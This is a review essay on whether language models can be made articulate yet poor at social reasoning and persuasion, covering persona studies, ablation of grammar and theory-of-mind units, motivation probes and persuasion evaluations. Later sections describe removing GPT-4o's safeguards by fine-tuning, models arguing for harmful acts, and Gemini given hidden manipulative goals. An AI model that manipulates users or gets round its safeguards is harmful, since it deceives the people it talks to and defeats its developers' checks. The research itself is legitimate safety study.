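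Experiments have shown that language models can play characters who understand less than the models do. In *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities to fit the persona they simulate*, Jiří Milička and colleagues (2024) had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, play 1,296 children aged one to six in false-belief tasks. The models answered correctly more often when playing older children, although GPT-4 sometimes did too well for the character's age. The characters' language also became more complex with age. Because verbal skill and social understanding were both lower in the younger characters, as one would expect of small children, the experiment produced no dissociation. A better test would have a model play an eloquent adult who misreads people, and measure both how clearly the character explains things and how much it sways a listener.

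Success in that test would still leave a practical problem, because a model that plays a tactless character keeps whatever skill it uses in its other roles, and a different prompt can bring that skill back. Someone worried that a model will manipulate its supervisors needs the skill to be missing, or at least very hard to elicit.

Post-training may also weaken what a model has copied. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled the records of hundreds of psychology experiments, with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. They gave models the transcript of each session and measured the probability the models assigned to the participant's actual choices. In almost every comparison, a model with only pretraining predicted people better than its post-trained version. This was true whether post-training had taught the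 model to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images. Post-trained models tend to give less varied answers, but further analysis showed that this does not fully explain the result.

The effects were small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But in the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations, even as the pretrained networks got better at predicting people. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that pretraining captures the shortcuts and biases that people's judgements depend on, and that training towards correct answers then overwrites them.

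None of this directly measures tact, but it suggests that an oddity a network learns from human writing may be lost in the training that turns it into an assistant, which is the kind of model most people use. The loss isn't inevitable. After extra training on data from psychology experiments, one model in the study, Centaur, predicted people's behavior better, even in experiments that weren't in its training data. A developer could probably find a way to preserve a human pattern.

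Binz and colleagues also tested the popular shortcut of describing a particular person to the model and asking it to respond as that person would. The descriptions included age, education and, where available, clinical diagnosis. Adding them barely changed how well the models predicted that individual, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations. Such descriptions may still make a model's answers look more human across a whole group, but telling a model that it is a 35-year-old autistic man is evidently a poor way to reproduce the strengths and weaknesses of a particular man who fits that description.

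### Learning about people from what a model lacks

Researchers can also use models to study people, and a mismatch between the two then becomes useful. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (November 2026), Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues used a model's lack of speech sounds to study how people name things. According to the leading theory, a person naming a picture first selects a word by its meaning and then assembles its sounds. Researchers have argued for decades about whether these stages are separate, and the computer models they used as evidence had the two stages built in.

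Yang and colleagues instead used LLaVA, a general-purpose model that accepts pictures and text. It selects words partly by meaning, but it writes its answers in fragments of spelling and has no stage that assembles sounds. They added random noise to its connections, one layer at a time, and had it name 175 pictures in about 37 million attempts. They then compared its errors with those of 88 people with aphasia who had named the same pictures. If people choose a word and assemble its sounds in separate stages, the damaged model should make errors of meaning, such as "dog" for "cat", on the same pictures as the patients, but the two should not match in this way on errors of sound, such as "mat" for "cat".

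That is roughly what they found. They sorted responses into eight categories. In six of them, patients and the model tended to give that type of response to the same pictures, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations were not reliably different from zero for the other two categories, which were real words that only sounded like the right one (0.11) and invented words unrelated to it (0.08). Yang and colleagues concluded that people do use a separate stage for sounds.

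The result is not clear-cut. Invented words that sounded like the right answer are also errors of sound, but these did match, with a correlation of 0.35. Yang and colleagues had made no firm prediction for this category, so the match doesn't contradict them, but they had to explain it afterwards. When they looked at single layers, the correlation for "mat"-type errors reached 0.27 in one of the 40, though picking the highest of 40 results tends to overstate the match. Spelling also carries a lot of information about sound, so a model trained only on text can still learn something about how words sound.

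Yang and colleagues suggest using the same method to find out whether pragmatics is independent of literal comprehension in people, by comparing models that have theory of mind with models that lack it. This would be much harder, because researchers can't tell from a language model's design whether it has theory of mind, whereas they can tell from LLaVA's design that it has no stage for assembling sounds. They would have to rely on the results of theory-of-mind tests, and they disagree about what those results mean for models.

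## Do models use separate parts for language and social reasoning?

A stroke can take away a person's language without taking away their understanding of other people, because the two depend on different parts of the brain. Researchers can deliberately switch off parts of a language model. If a model's language and social reasoning also depend on different parts, a developer might be able to remove most of one and keep the other. The separation alone wouldn't impair either skill unless someone damaged one of the parts, just as it doesn't make a healthy person tactless.

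Much of the research on this question starts from a distinction proposed by Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models*. Formal competence is knowing a language's rules, and functional competence is using the language. A typical formal rule requires "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", because the verb agrees with "dogs" even though "bedroom" is closer. Functional competence includes theory of mind and pragmatics.

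Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had nearly mastered formal competence in English but were inconsistent in functional competence. Since different brain networks handle the two in people, they proposed that a model that uses language as people do might need specialised machinery for formal competence, separate from the parts that handle functional competence. Developers could build this division into a model, or it could emerge during training. The experiments below look for a division that emerged in models designed without a separate part for language.

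Formal competence is narrower than verbal skill. A model could get every verb ending right and still explain photosynthesis badly, because a clear explanation depends on knowing the facts and guessing well what the reader already knows. So an experiment that separates grammar from social reasoning doesn't show that a model could lose its social reasoning and stay articulate.

### Two ways of looking

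A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and a block of simple units, or neurons, which process that information further. Each unit has an activation, a number that depends on the text. To ablate a unit, researchers replace its activation with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on a different text, and then see which tasks the model does worse on. Zero is the crudest choice, since units rarely have that value in normal use and the model may fail simply because its activity has become abnormal.

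One way to look for separate parts is to find the circuit for each task, meaning the smallest set of connections with which the model can still do it. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, did this with pairs of inputs that need different answers. "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are", and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". They estimated how much each connection contributes to the right answer and kept the most important ones. Everywhere else, they fed the model activity from the wrong sentence. If it still answers correctly, the circuit contains what the task needs. They measured this as faithfulness:

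F = (m<sub>C</sub> − m<sub>∅</sub>) / (m − m<sub>∅</sub>)

Here m is the whole model's score on the task, m<sub>C</sub> is its score with only the circuit intact, and m<sub>∅</sub> is its score when all the activity comes from the wrong sentence. For each task, they took the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85.

They then compared circuits in two ways. Overlap is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either:

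overlap = |C<sub>1</sub> ∩ C<sub>2</sub>| / |C<sub>1</sub> ∪ C<sub>2</sub>|

If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 20, their overlap is 20/180, or 0.11. Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, using the same formula for F. It can be high even when overlap is low, because the few connections the circuits share may be the important ones.

The other approach borrows the localizer from brain imaging. Researchers give the model the same kinds of false-belief and photograph stories as in the brain scans, and record every unit's activation. For each unit they calculate a t-statistic:

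t = (x̄<sub>social</sub> − x̄<sub>control</sub>) / √(s²<sub>social</sub>/n<sub>social</sub> + s²<sub>control</sub>/n<sub>control</sub>)

The top line is the difference between the unit's average activations for the two kinds of story. The bottom line is the uncertainty in that difference, which depends on how much the activations vary (s²) and on the number of stories (n). A high t means that the unit reliably responds more to the social stories. Researchers then ablate the highest-ranked units, often 1% of the total, and compare the damage with that from ablating the same number of random units, because removing any 1% of a network may do some harm.

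### Does grammar have its own machinery?

Hanna and colleagues compared ten tasks in five models that had only been pretrained and had between 2 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Five tasks tested formal competence, including subject-verb agreement and the plurals of invented words (one "trult", two "trults"). The other five tested functional competence, such as naming the capital of France or remembering which object is in which box. None tested social reasoning, because models of this size were too poor at it for the method to work well.

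Most of the circuits were tiny. Subject-verb agreement needed 0.71% of a model's connections on average, and remembering the colours of objects needed 3%. The formal tasks shared little of their circuits with each other, which suggests that the models had no single circuit for language. The median overlap between two formal tasks was 0.15, against 0.11 both between two functional tasks and between a formal task and a functional one. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital had an overlap of 0.43. Every task used one set of connections between blocks of neurons, running through the whole depth of the model, and this accounted for some of the overlap.

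The results differed for cross-task faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's performance on one task is recovered by a circuit for another. The circuit for one formal task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, and functional circuits recovered 14% on other functional tasks. Between the two groups, the medians were only 1% and 5%. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks were grouped together, separately from the functional ones. The separation was even clearer when they repeated the analysis with single neurons instead of connections.

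They argue that task transfer should count at least as much as overlap, because overlap weighs vital and trivial connections equally. Still, an 11% overlap is very little. A circuit that handles one rule of grammar mostly can't handle another. The divide between language and social reasoning in these models is therefore partial, and nothing in them resembles the human brain's single language network.

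Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found a much sharper divide in larger models. They tested six, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all post-trained to follow instructions. Their 46 tasks covered language (8), formal reasoning such as arithmetic, logic and computer code (20), physical reasoning (9) and social reasoning (9). They also used pairs of inputs with different answers. For each neuron they calculated

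attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

so a neuron scored highly only if it registered the difference between the two inputs and also affected the answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1%, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons, depending on the model.

These neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. To test whether the neurons mattered, Han and colleagues ablated those important for one task while the model did another. Ablating the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 percentage points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on all other tasks. The damaged models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, roughly like some people with aphasia.

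These results are closer to those of Hanna and colleagues than they look. The divide was sharpest among the most important neurons. When Han and colleagues included the top 5% for each task, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found in smaller models. Grammar seems to use a small set of parts of its own and a much larger set that it shares with other tasks. The comparison is loose, because Han and colleagues counted neurons, while Hanna and colleagues counted connections.

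Han and colleagues suggest that models develop separate parts for different abilities to avoid interference. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may have to parse a sentence, work out a motive and judge a bullet's path all at once, and those calculations would disrupt one another if they used the same neurons. During training, an adjustment that improves one ability can also spoil another that depends on the same parts. Specialised brain areas are often said to save energy, since only a few need to be active at once, but that can't explain the division in models, because training doesn't penalise them for using more neurons. If interference is the reason, training that weakened a model's social reasoning might leave its grammar alone. Han and colleagues didn't test that, since they only altered the activity of models that were already trained.

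Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues had already used the localizer method to find units that respond very differently to sentences and to lists of non-words. Ablating these units badly impaired the models' language, which was evidence that they were language-selective. Hanna and colleagues doubt that this reveals a language network. Some units in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and a search for big differences is likely to pick them up. Setting such units to zero wrecks a model whatever they normally do. The ablations by Han and colleagues are less open to this objection, because the researchers substituted activations from normal text and found that other abilities survived.

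Small lesions can be selective even when large ones aren't. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that ablating the 0.5% of units most important for grammatical agreement lowered grammar scores by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. With 5% of units, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so choosing the units carefully made little difference. The paper also found that various kinds of agreement depend on the same units.

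The choice of method can also matter. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes an attempt to separate Chinese from English in 17 models. Ablating the neurons most selective for Chinese hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating those most selective for English reliably hurt English more in only five. The details also depended on how importance was measured.

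### Can researchers damage social reasoning alone?

Early attempts with localizers were discouraging. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) studied 11 language models and five vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. They looked for theory-of-mind units by comparing ten false-belief stories with ten stories about photographs, and for mathematics units by comparing hard sums with easy ones. They then set the top 1% of units to zero.

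On three sets of theory-of-mind questions, removing the theory-of-mind units did not reduce the language models' performance significantly more than removing random units. Removing the mathematics units caused a larger average drop on all three sets than removing the theory-of-mind units did. On one set of mathematics problems, performance fell most after removing the units that had responded least to sums.

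So the method didn't find a social part in any useful sense. Jamaa and colleagues used only ten stories of each kind, so they may have picked the wrong units. A more basic problem is that a localizer ranks units by how differently they respond to two kinds of story, and a unit can respond strongly to false beliefs without having much influence on the answer.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used far more material, with 100 new items for each type of story or question. They mainly wanted to know whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatics, as people do to some extent. They began by giving 48 models 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions. Models that did well on one kind tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.68.

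That correlation might exist only because larger models are better at most things. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tried to predict each model's pragmatics score from its size, whether it had been post-trained, and one other score. Adding its theory-of-mind score improved the prediction more than adding its score on two language tests. One tested grammar, and the other tested whether the model could tell if one sentence follows from another.

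This suggests that theory of mind and pragmatics share something beyond a general command of language. Damaging the shared part should lower both, which might help a developer who wanted to weaken a model's social skill. But the shared part may not be specifically social. Both kinds of question usually require following a short scene, while the grammar test involves comparing single sentences. A model that had trouble following a story would do badly on both kinds of question but could still have perfect grammar.

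Tsvilodub and colleagues ablated up to 1% of the units in 20 of the models, using eight versions of the localizer to select them. As a control, they removed the same number of units that had barely distinguished between the two kinds of story. Removing the theory-of-mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics slightly more than the control did, but most of the drop had little to do with the choice of units. On the scale of their statistical analysis, theory of mind fell by 0.25, of which only 0.06 was beyond the effect of the control. For pragmatics, the figures were 0.30 and 0.07.

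The effect on language is less certain. The estimated drop on the language tests was 0.13, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.35, which is compatible with no harm and also with as much harm as theory of mind suffered. The researchers had predicted that pragmatics would suffer more than language. The estimated difference was in that direction, but its interval also included zero. The experiment therefore gives some support for shared social machinery but leaves open whether that machinery is separate from language.

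In a follow-up test on some of the models, ablating the units hurt entity tracking, the ability to remember which object is in which box, about as much as it hurt theory of mind and pragmatics. A false-belief story also requires a reader to remember where the object was, where it went and who saw it move, so some of the shared units may track this kind of information.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, found something similar in parameters instead of units. They estimated how much a small change in each parameter would worsen a model's answers to theory-of-mind questions, and excluded those also important for predicting ordinary text. They then replaced the remaining sensitive parameters with an average value. Changing as few as 0.001% of the parameters lowered theory-of-mind scores substantially, while random changes had no effect. In one version of Llama, an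 open model from Meta, the average score fell from 60.6% to 50.9%. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose only from 6.25 to 6.44.

The damage went beyond social reasoning. The models also got worse at copying out a passage, especially a long one, and most did worse on a broad test of academic knowledge. Wu and colleagues traced the harm to the mechanism these models use to track the positions of words. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, a model that handles position differently. The failures on false-belief tests therefore don't show that the models have a separate part for social reasoning, since a person who kept losing their place on the page would also fail those tests without having a social deficit.

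Oddly, one version of Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, answered 18.5% of one type of false-belief question correctly before the change and 54.5% after it. But it did worse on several control questions in which the character knew the truth, so its average stayed at about 38%. So a drop in the average doesn't always mean that a model has become worse at following mistaken beliefs.

If these ablations mainly disrupt a model's ability to keep track of people and objects in a text, they are a poor way to make a model that is articulate but handles people badly, because a model also needs that ability to explain things.

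Han and colleagues used simpler and more varied social tasks, which relied less on memory for a story. In one, a model given "Ali lauded Wei in front of the class" should answer that Wei feels proud, and its answer should change if "lauded" is replaced with "shamed". Other tasks asked what someone wanted, who was whose boss, or whether an act was moral. Ablating the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on other social tasks and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains.

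The damage to social tasks was four times as large, but the difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.074). Ablating the neurons for other domains lowered scores on the social tasks by 3.7 points, which wasn't significantly different from 7.9 either. The social tasks also overlapped less with one another than the tasks in any other domain, so reading an emotion and judging a moral question may use largely different parts of a model.

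Han and colleagues tested whether social questions appear to use the same parts of a model only because they share words for people and feelings. They used GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 showed a broad division between language and everything else, but no separation between social, physical and formal reasoning. Vocabulary alone therefore doesn't explain the finer divisions in the newer models.

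Ablating the neurons for social tasks seems to do little harm to grammar. Ablating the neurons for non-language tasks lowered accuracy on language tasks by only 0.38 points on average. Nine of the 38 non-language tasks were social, so even if ablating their neurons had caused the whole drop, it would have lowered language accuracy by about 1.6 points on average.

The bigger difficulty is damaging social reasoning enough. The figure of 7.9 points already overstates the effect of losing these neurons, because the researchers replaced each activation with its value from the opposite case. Neurons that would normally register praise registered shame instead, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the six models, they also tried average values and zeros, which remove the information without misleading the model. Social accuracy fell by only 1.9 points with averages and 1.5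 with zeros, compared with 5.6 with the misleading values. The model could evidently manage most of the tasks without these neurons, perhaps because others carry the same information.

A larger lesion does more harm but is less selective. In the same model, averaged over all four domains, ablating the top 5% of neurons for a task lowered accuracy by 43 points on related tasks and by nearly 17 on unrelated ones. A developer using this method would have to choose between a small, precise lesion that leaves most social reasoning intact and a large one that also damages other abilities.

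It isn't clear that stronger models would be easier to divide. All these studies used open models, because ablation requires access to a model's inner workings, and today's best models are much more capable than the ones tested. Among the six models that Han and colleagues tested, there was no obvious trend between size and how sharply the model divided. A model with 32 billion parameters had the sharpest divisions, and models with 24 and 70 billion had the least sharp.

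### Functions spread across many neurons

Researchers might be looking for the wrong kind of part, because a function can depend on a pattern of activity across many neurons, each of which also takes part in other patterns. These patterns are like two roads on a map, one running north-east and the other north-west. Travelling along either road changes both latitude and longitude, but if the axes are turned by 45 degrees, each road has its own coordinate. In a network, a set of such directions is called a subspace, and researchers can remove one without removing any whole neuron.

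Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained mathematical transformations to find subspaces for pairs of tasks. They then removed each subspace in turn and scored the result:

D = max(min(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) − max(c<sub>1</sub>, c<sub>2</sub>), 0)

Here s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub> are the losses in accuracy on each task when the researchers remove that task's subspace, and c<sub>1</sub> and c<sub>2</sub> are the accidental losses on the other task. D is positive only if the smaller intended loss exceeds the larger accidental one, so a high score means a clear double dissociation.

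In one pair of tasks, the first was to respond in the opposite direction to a signal, and the second was to judge which of two signals was stronger. In one type of network, ablating whole neurons scored 0 because it caused too much unintended damage. Removing subspaces found by rotation, as in the map example, scored 0.37, and using a more flexible transformation scored 0.47. The network could lose either ability and largely keep the other, but a search for specialised neurons would not have found a way to do this.

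But these were recurrent networks with 256 units, doing simple laboratory tasks that involved no language. Saha and colleagues also studied three language models, all small by current standards. The abstract mentions ablation for language models too, but the researchers tested those models differently. They found one subspace that grouped sentences by grammatical structure and another that grouped them by meaning. This shows that a model's activity contains information about grammar and meaning in separable forms, but not that the model could still use one after losing the other. The researchers list tests of behaviour as a next step, and they didn't study social reasoning.

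The method could still help test social skill if a model's social reasoning is spread over neurons that also handle language. Removing a subspace might then disrupt social reasoning while sparing language, where removing neurons would disrupt too little or too much. Plaut's damaged reading network suggests that this wouldn't require the model to have a social module.

### Would selective damage make a model less persuasive?

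None of these experiments measured persuasion. They used social questions with right answers, such as how Wei feels or where somebody will look for their keys. A model that loses eight points on such questions might argue for a policy just as well as before. It might also argue much worse, if it needs the lost ability to work out which objection is bothering the listener. Human evidence isn't much help in settling this, because people's theory-of-mind scores only weakly predict even everyday social success.

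A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ablate the social neurons or a social subspace in an open model and have it discuss a policy with volunteers. Other volunteers would discuss the policy with the intact model or a copy with an equal amount of random damage, and a control group would discuss something unrelated. The researchers would compare how far each group's attitudes moved. They would also have each version of the model explain an unfamiliar topic to other people, then quiz those people on it.

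The quiz is important because existing studies measure language with tests such as verb agreement and plurals of invented words, which a model could pass while still explaining things badly. If the damaged model taught people as well as the intact one but changed fewer minds, it would be articulate but unpersuasive in the relevant sense. If its explanations got worse by about as much as its persuasion, the ablation would probably have damaged something both skills need, such as keeping track of what has already come up in the conversation.

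## Do models have anything that acts like motivation?

A model could have an intact ability to persuade but still persuade badly because it doesn't use that ability. In people, motivation may affect both learning social skills, as the social motivation account of autism proposes, and using them, as in apathy after brain damage.

### Practice during training

A lack of interest can't reduce the practice a network gets in pretraining, but something like interest could matter in post-training. Part of post-training strengthens the model's own replies that score well, so what the model practises depends on what it already tends to write. If it refuses almost every request of a certain kind, it produces few attempts for the training to improve, much as a child who avoids faces gets little practice at reading them.

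Developers also steer this process, usually by rewarding politeness and helpfulness and by training models to refuse some kinds of persuasion, such as recruiting for terrorists. Post-training might therefore leave a model better at reassuring people than at pressuring them. The gap would probably be smaller than in a child, because the model has already learned from the sermons, sales letters and political speeches in its pretraining text. Researchers could test this by training a model to stop refusing and then measuring how well it persuades.

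### Asking models how motivated they are

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of motivation in models that had finished training. They studied OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They assembled 1,305 tasks, from writing a mystery story to counting to a billion, and asked each model to rate its motivation for each one from 0 to 100. In separate sessions, they had the models do the tasks and choose between pairs of them.

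When Nahum and colleagues asked the models for their ratings twice, the two sets had an average correlation of 0.88. Programming tasks tended to get high ratings and repetitive tasks low ones, and the type of task accounted for 68% of the variation. The researchers also asked about other aspects of each task. Ratings of interest, challenge and value rose and fell together, like parts of wanting to do a task. Mastery and a lack of fear also went together, like parts of feeling able to do it. These two groups had a correlation of 0.66, so the models' reports only partly separated wanting to do a task from feeling able to do it.

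GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, from 1 to 7 on criteria such as completeness and effort. The models' motivation ratings correlated with the average grade at 0.33 when made before a task, and at 0.41 when made afterwards, when the model could see its own answer. Studies of people find links of about this strength between motivation and performance.

The models' choices also loosely matched their ratings. When a model was offered the same pair of tasks twice and picked the same one both times, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other on average. But models chose the higher-rated task only about 58% of the time, though ties between ratings may have lowered that figure.

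Nahum and colleagues then tried to change the models' motivation by adding a short message before each task. They wrote eight messages to motivate the models, for example by promising $1,000 or threatening punishment, and two to demotivate them, by calling the task meaningless or the effort futile. These are some of the results, averaged over the five models:

| Message | Motivation rating before the task (0–100) | Graded performance (1–7) |
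|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 5.41 |
| Competition | 84.2 | 5.39 |
| Encouragement | 83.9 | 5.34 |
| Reward of $1,000 | 82.4 | 5.22 |
| Loss of money | 91.3 | 5.18 |
| Punishment | 87.4 | 4.87 |
| Effort is futile | 68.1 | 5.16 |
| Task is meaningless | 55.5 | 5.00 |

All eight motivating messages raised the average rating, and both demotivating ones lowered it. None of the ten improved average performance. The threat of punishment raised ratings by 12 points but harmed performance more than either demotivating message did. There were small exceptions in individual models, such as Gemini, which did slightly better when told it was in a competition. GPT-4o gave higher ratings after reading that effort was futile, and then did worse.

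If the ratings measured a drive that makes a model work harder, messages that raised the ratings should have improved its work. Threats can harm people's performance too, but even encouragement didn't help the models. The messages affected which tasks models chose much more than how well they did them. A model picked a task 81% of the time when it came with a promise of money and 12.5% when it came with the futility message.

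All five models are now several generations old, and none reasoned at length before answering. Many newer models do, and a model that can vary how long it thinks has more scope to vary its effort.

### Imitation or motivation?

Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation. Another explanation is that models only reproduce how people talk about tasks. People call counting tedious and stories fun, so a network that has learned to predict human text will do the same. In support of this, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with people's estimates of how motivated a typical human would be. The models even rated volunteering at an animal shelter highly, although they can't do it.

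The link with performance also has a fairly ordinary explanation. Up to 239 of the tasks either required a body or were tasks models should refuse for legal or ethical reasons. When a model gives such a task a low rating and then fails to do it, the rating may simply reflect the model's limits. No model could have counted to a billion either, because the researchers cut off every answer at 1,000 tokens (pieces of words). The futility message includes the phrase "there is no point in trying hard", and a model trained to follow instructions may treat that as permission to write less.

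Using GPT-4o as the judge is another weakness. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked models about their usual behaviour and compared their answers with ratings of samples of their writing. The average correlation with ratings by 151 people was only 0.09. On one trait, responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions had a correlation of 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. That difference was barely significant, and it concerns general traits, not particular tasks. Still, AI judges and the models they grade may have similar standards for good work that people don't share.

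Other studies also find that models' self-reports are poor guides to their behavior. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports this for stable personality traits, and *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports it for statements closely matched to the situations researchers then tested.

Asking about a specific action can work better. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes towards a task, then gave them the task in the same conversation. The average correlation between the models' answers and their behavior was 0.40 across risk-taking, honesty about confidence and sycophancy (going along with other people's opinions). When the task came in a new conversation, the correlation persisted for honesty but fell sharply for sycophancy, the most social of the three. A model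 may act on a stated intention mainly because the statement is still in the text. That can't explain the 0.33 that Nahum and colleagues found, since the models gave those ratings in separate sessions.

Better evidence would be something inside a model that registers how much it favours a task and also controls what it does. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, searched for this in two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between many pairs of tasks and worked out a utility for each task, a score for how strongly the model favoured it. Then they looked for a pattern in the model's activity that predicted the utility:

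predicted utility = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at the end of the task description, w is a list of weights that the researchers call the preference vector, and b is a constant. For tasks not used to find w, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

Gilg and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a network's internal activity. When they subtracted the preference vector from one task and added it to the alternative, Gemma chose the first task about 1% of the time. When they swapped the addition and subtraction, Gemma chose that first task about 99% of the time. A random pattern of the same size had no effect.

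The preference vector also depends on which character the model is playing. As an ordinary assistant, Gemma had a stronger signal for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When a prompt told it to play an evil character, the same harmful tasks had the stronger signal.

Changing the signal changes what the model does, not just how it talks about tasks. This doesn't rule out imitation, since a model playing a character with tastes has to keep track of those tastes. But a pattern that controls choices acts partly like motivation, even if the model first learned it by imitating people. However, steering in this way didn't control choices in the larger Qwen model, and the main experiment measured which task Gemma chose, not how hard it tried afterwards.

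Researchers could test effort directly by steering a model away from persuading while it talks to volunteers, then measuring how far the volunteers' attitudes move and how well they understand the model's explanations. Repeating the ratings on a model that has only been pretrained would also help. If post-training barely changed the ratings, they would probably be a product of human text.

### Trying and succeeding

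A model's willingness to persuade is how readily it tries, and its ability is how much it changes people's attitudes when it does. An experiment that measures only changes in attitude combines the two, so a model that refuses and a model that argues badly can get the same score.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, counted attempts to persuade, whether or not they worked. They told each model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, from harmless opinions to calls for mass murder. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, also among the models tested, classed each reply as an attempt, a refusal or neither. A reply was neither if, for example, the model discussed a crime without arguing for it. Three researchers checked a sample, and their majority verdict agreed with the automatic one 84% of the time.

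Every model tried to persuade on every harmless topic, but they differed widely on the most harmful ones. GPT-4o tried to talk others into harmful acts in 59 of 100 cases but refused every time the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts, so its safeguards evidently covered persuasion less well than direct help.

Kowal and colleagues also gave GPT-4o extra training designed to remove its safeguards. Its refusal rate fell from between 9% and 39%, depending on the type of harm, to at most 2%. Compliance was easy to restore, but the researchers didn't measure whether the new arguments would have convinced anyone, so the result doesn't show whether refusing had weakened the model's ability to persuade.

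Counting attempts also doesn't separate half-hearted attempts from strong ones. When the researchers told models to persuade with different degrees of intensity, the evaluator could usually tell whether a model had tried to persuade, but it rarely rated the intensity correctly on a 100-point scale. People with weak motivation often put in less effort rather than refuse, and this test could easily fail to detect a model that does the same.

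Willingness to persuade varies widely between developers. In a follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 tried to persuade users on fewer than 10% of the most harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried on almost all of them, compared with 35% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3's rate fell from about 90% to about 25% when it reasoned more before replying. So a newer, more capable model may be either more or less willing to persuade.

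Using more forceful tactics also doesn't reliably change more minds. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and in one of two conditions they also instructed it to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

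In the policy discussions, Gemini used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only the goal. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, though this may be because Gemini used them on people who were already resisting. The extra manipulation had some effect in other areas, including on people's preferences between health supplements. But a model trained not to manipulate would evidently keep much of its persuasiveness.

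### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A model might be able to persuade, and do so on request, but not by default. In *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra tested this by having simulated users ask five models everyday questions taken from Reddit. The conversations covered politics, marketing, mental health and requests for simple explanations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then searched the replies for 40 persuasive techniques.

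It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the models' 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of popular human replies to the same questions. Logical appeals were by far the most common, appearing in 68.9% of the models' replies. In the conversations about mental health, the models relied more on encouragement.

These figures rest on a very broad definition of persuasion, so they are weak evidence that models are compulsive persuaders. Logical appeals were most common, at 82%, in the conversations where the user wanted a simple explanation. A good answer to "why is the sky blue?" gives reasons, which count as a logical appeal even if the writer has no wish to change anyone's mind. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that a reply can contain a persuasive technique without being persuasive. They used simulated users, so they couldn't measure whether anyone's views changed.

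Their comparison with models told to persuade is more informative. The instruction raised logical appeals to 77.4% and made the models much more likely to frame an issue favourably. It also cut invitations for the user to reflect by 17.6 percentage points, to 3.7% of replies. Models therefore hold back somewhat by default, but a single instruction can change that. Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the test that Kowal and colleagues designed, includes a control condition without the instruction to persuade, so other researchers can make similar comparisons.

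### Would an instruction undo a lack of motivation?

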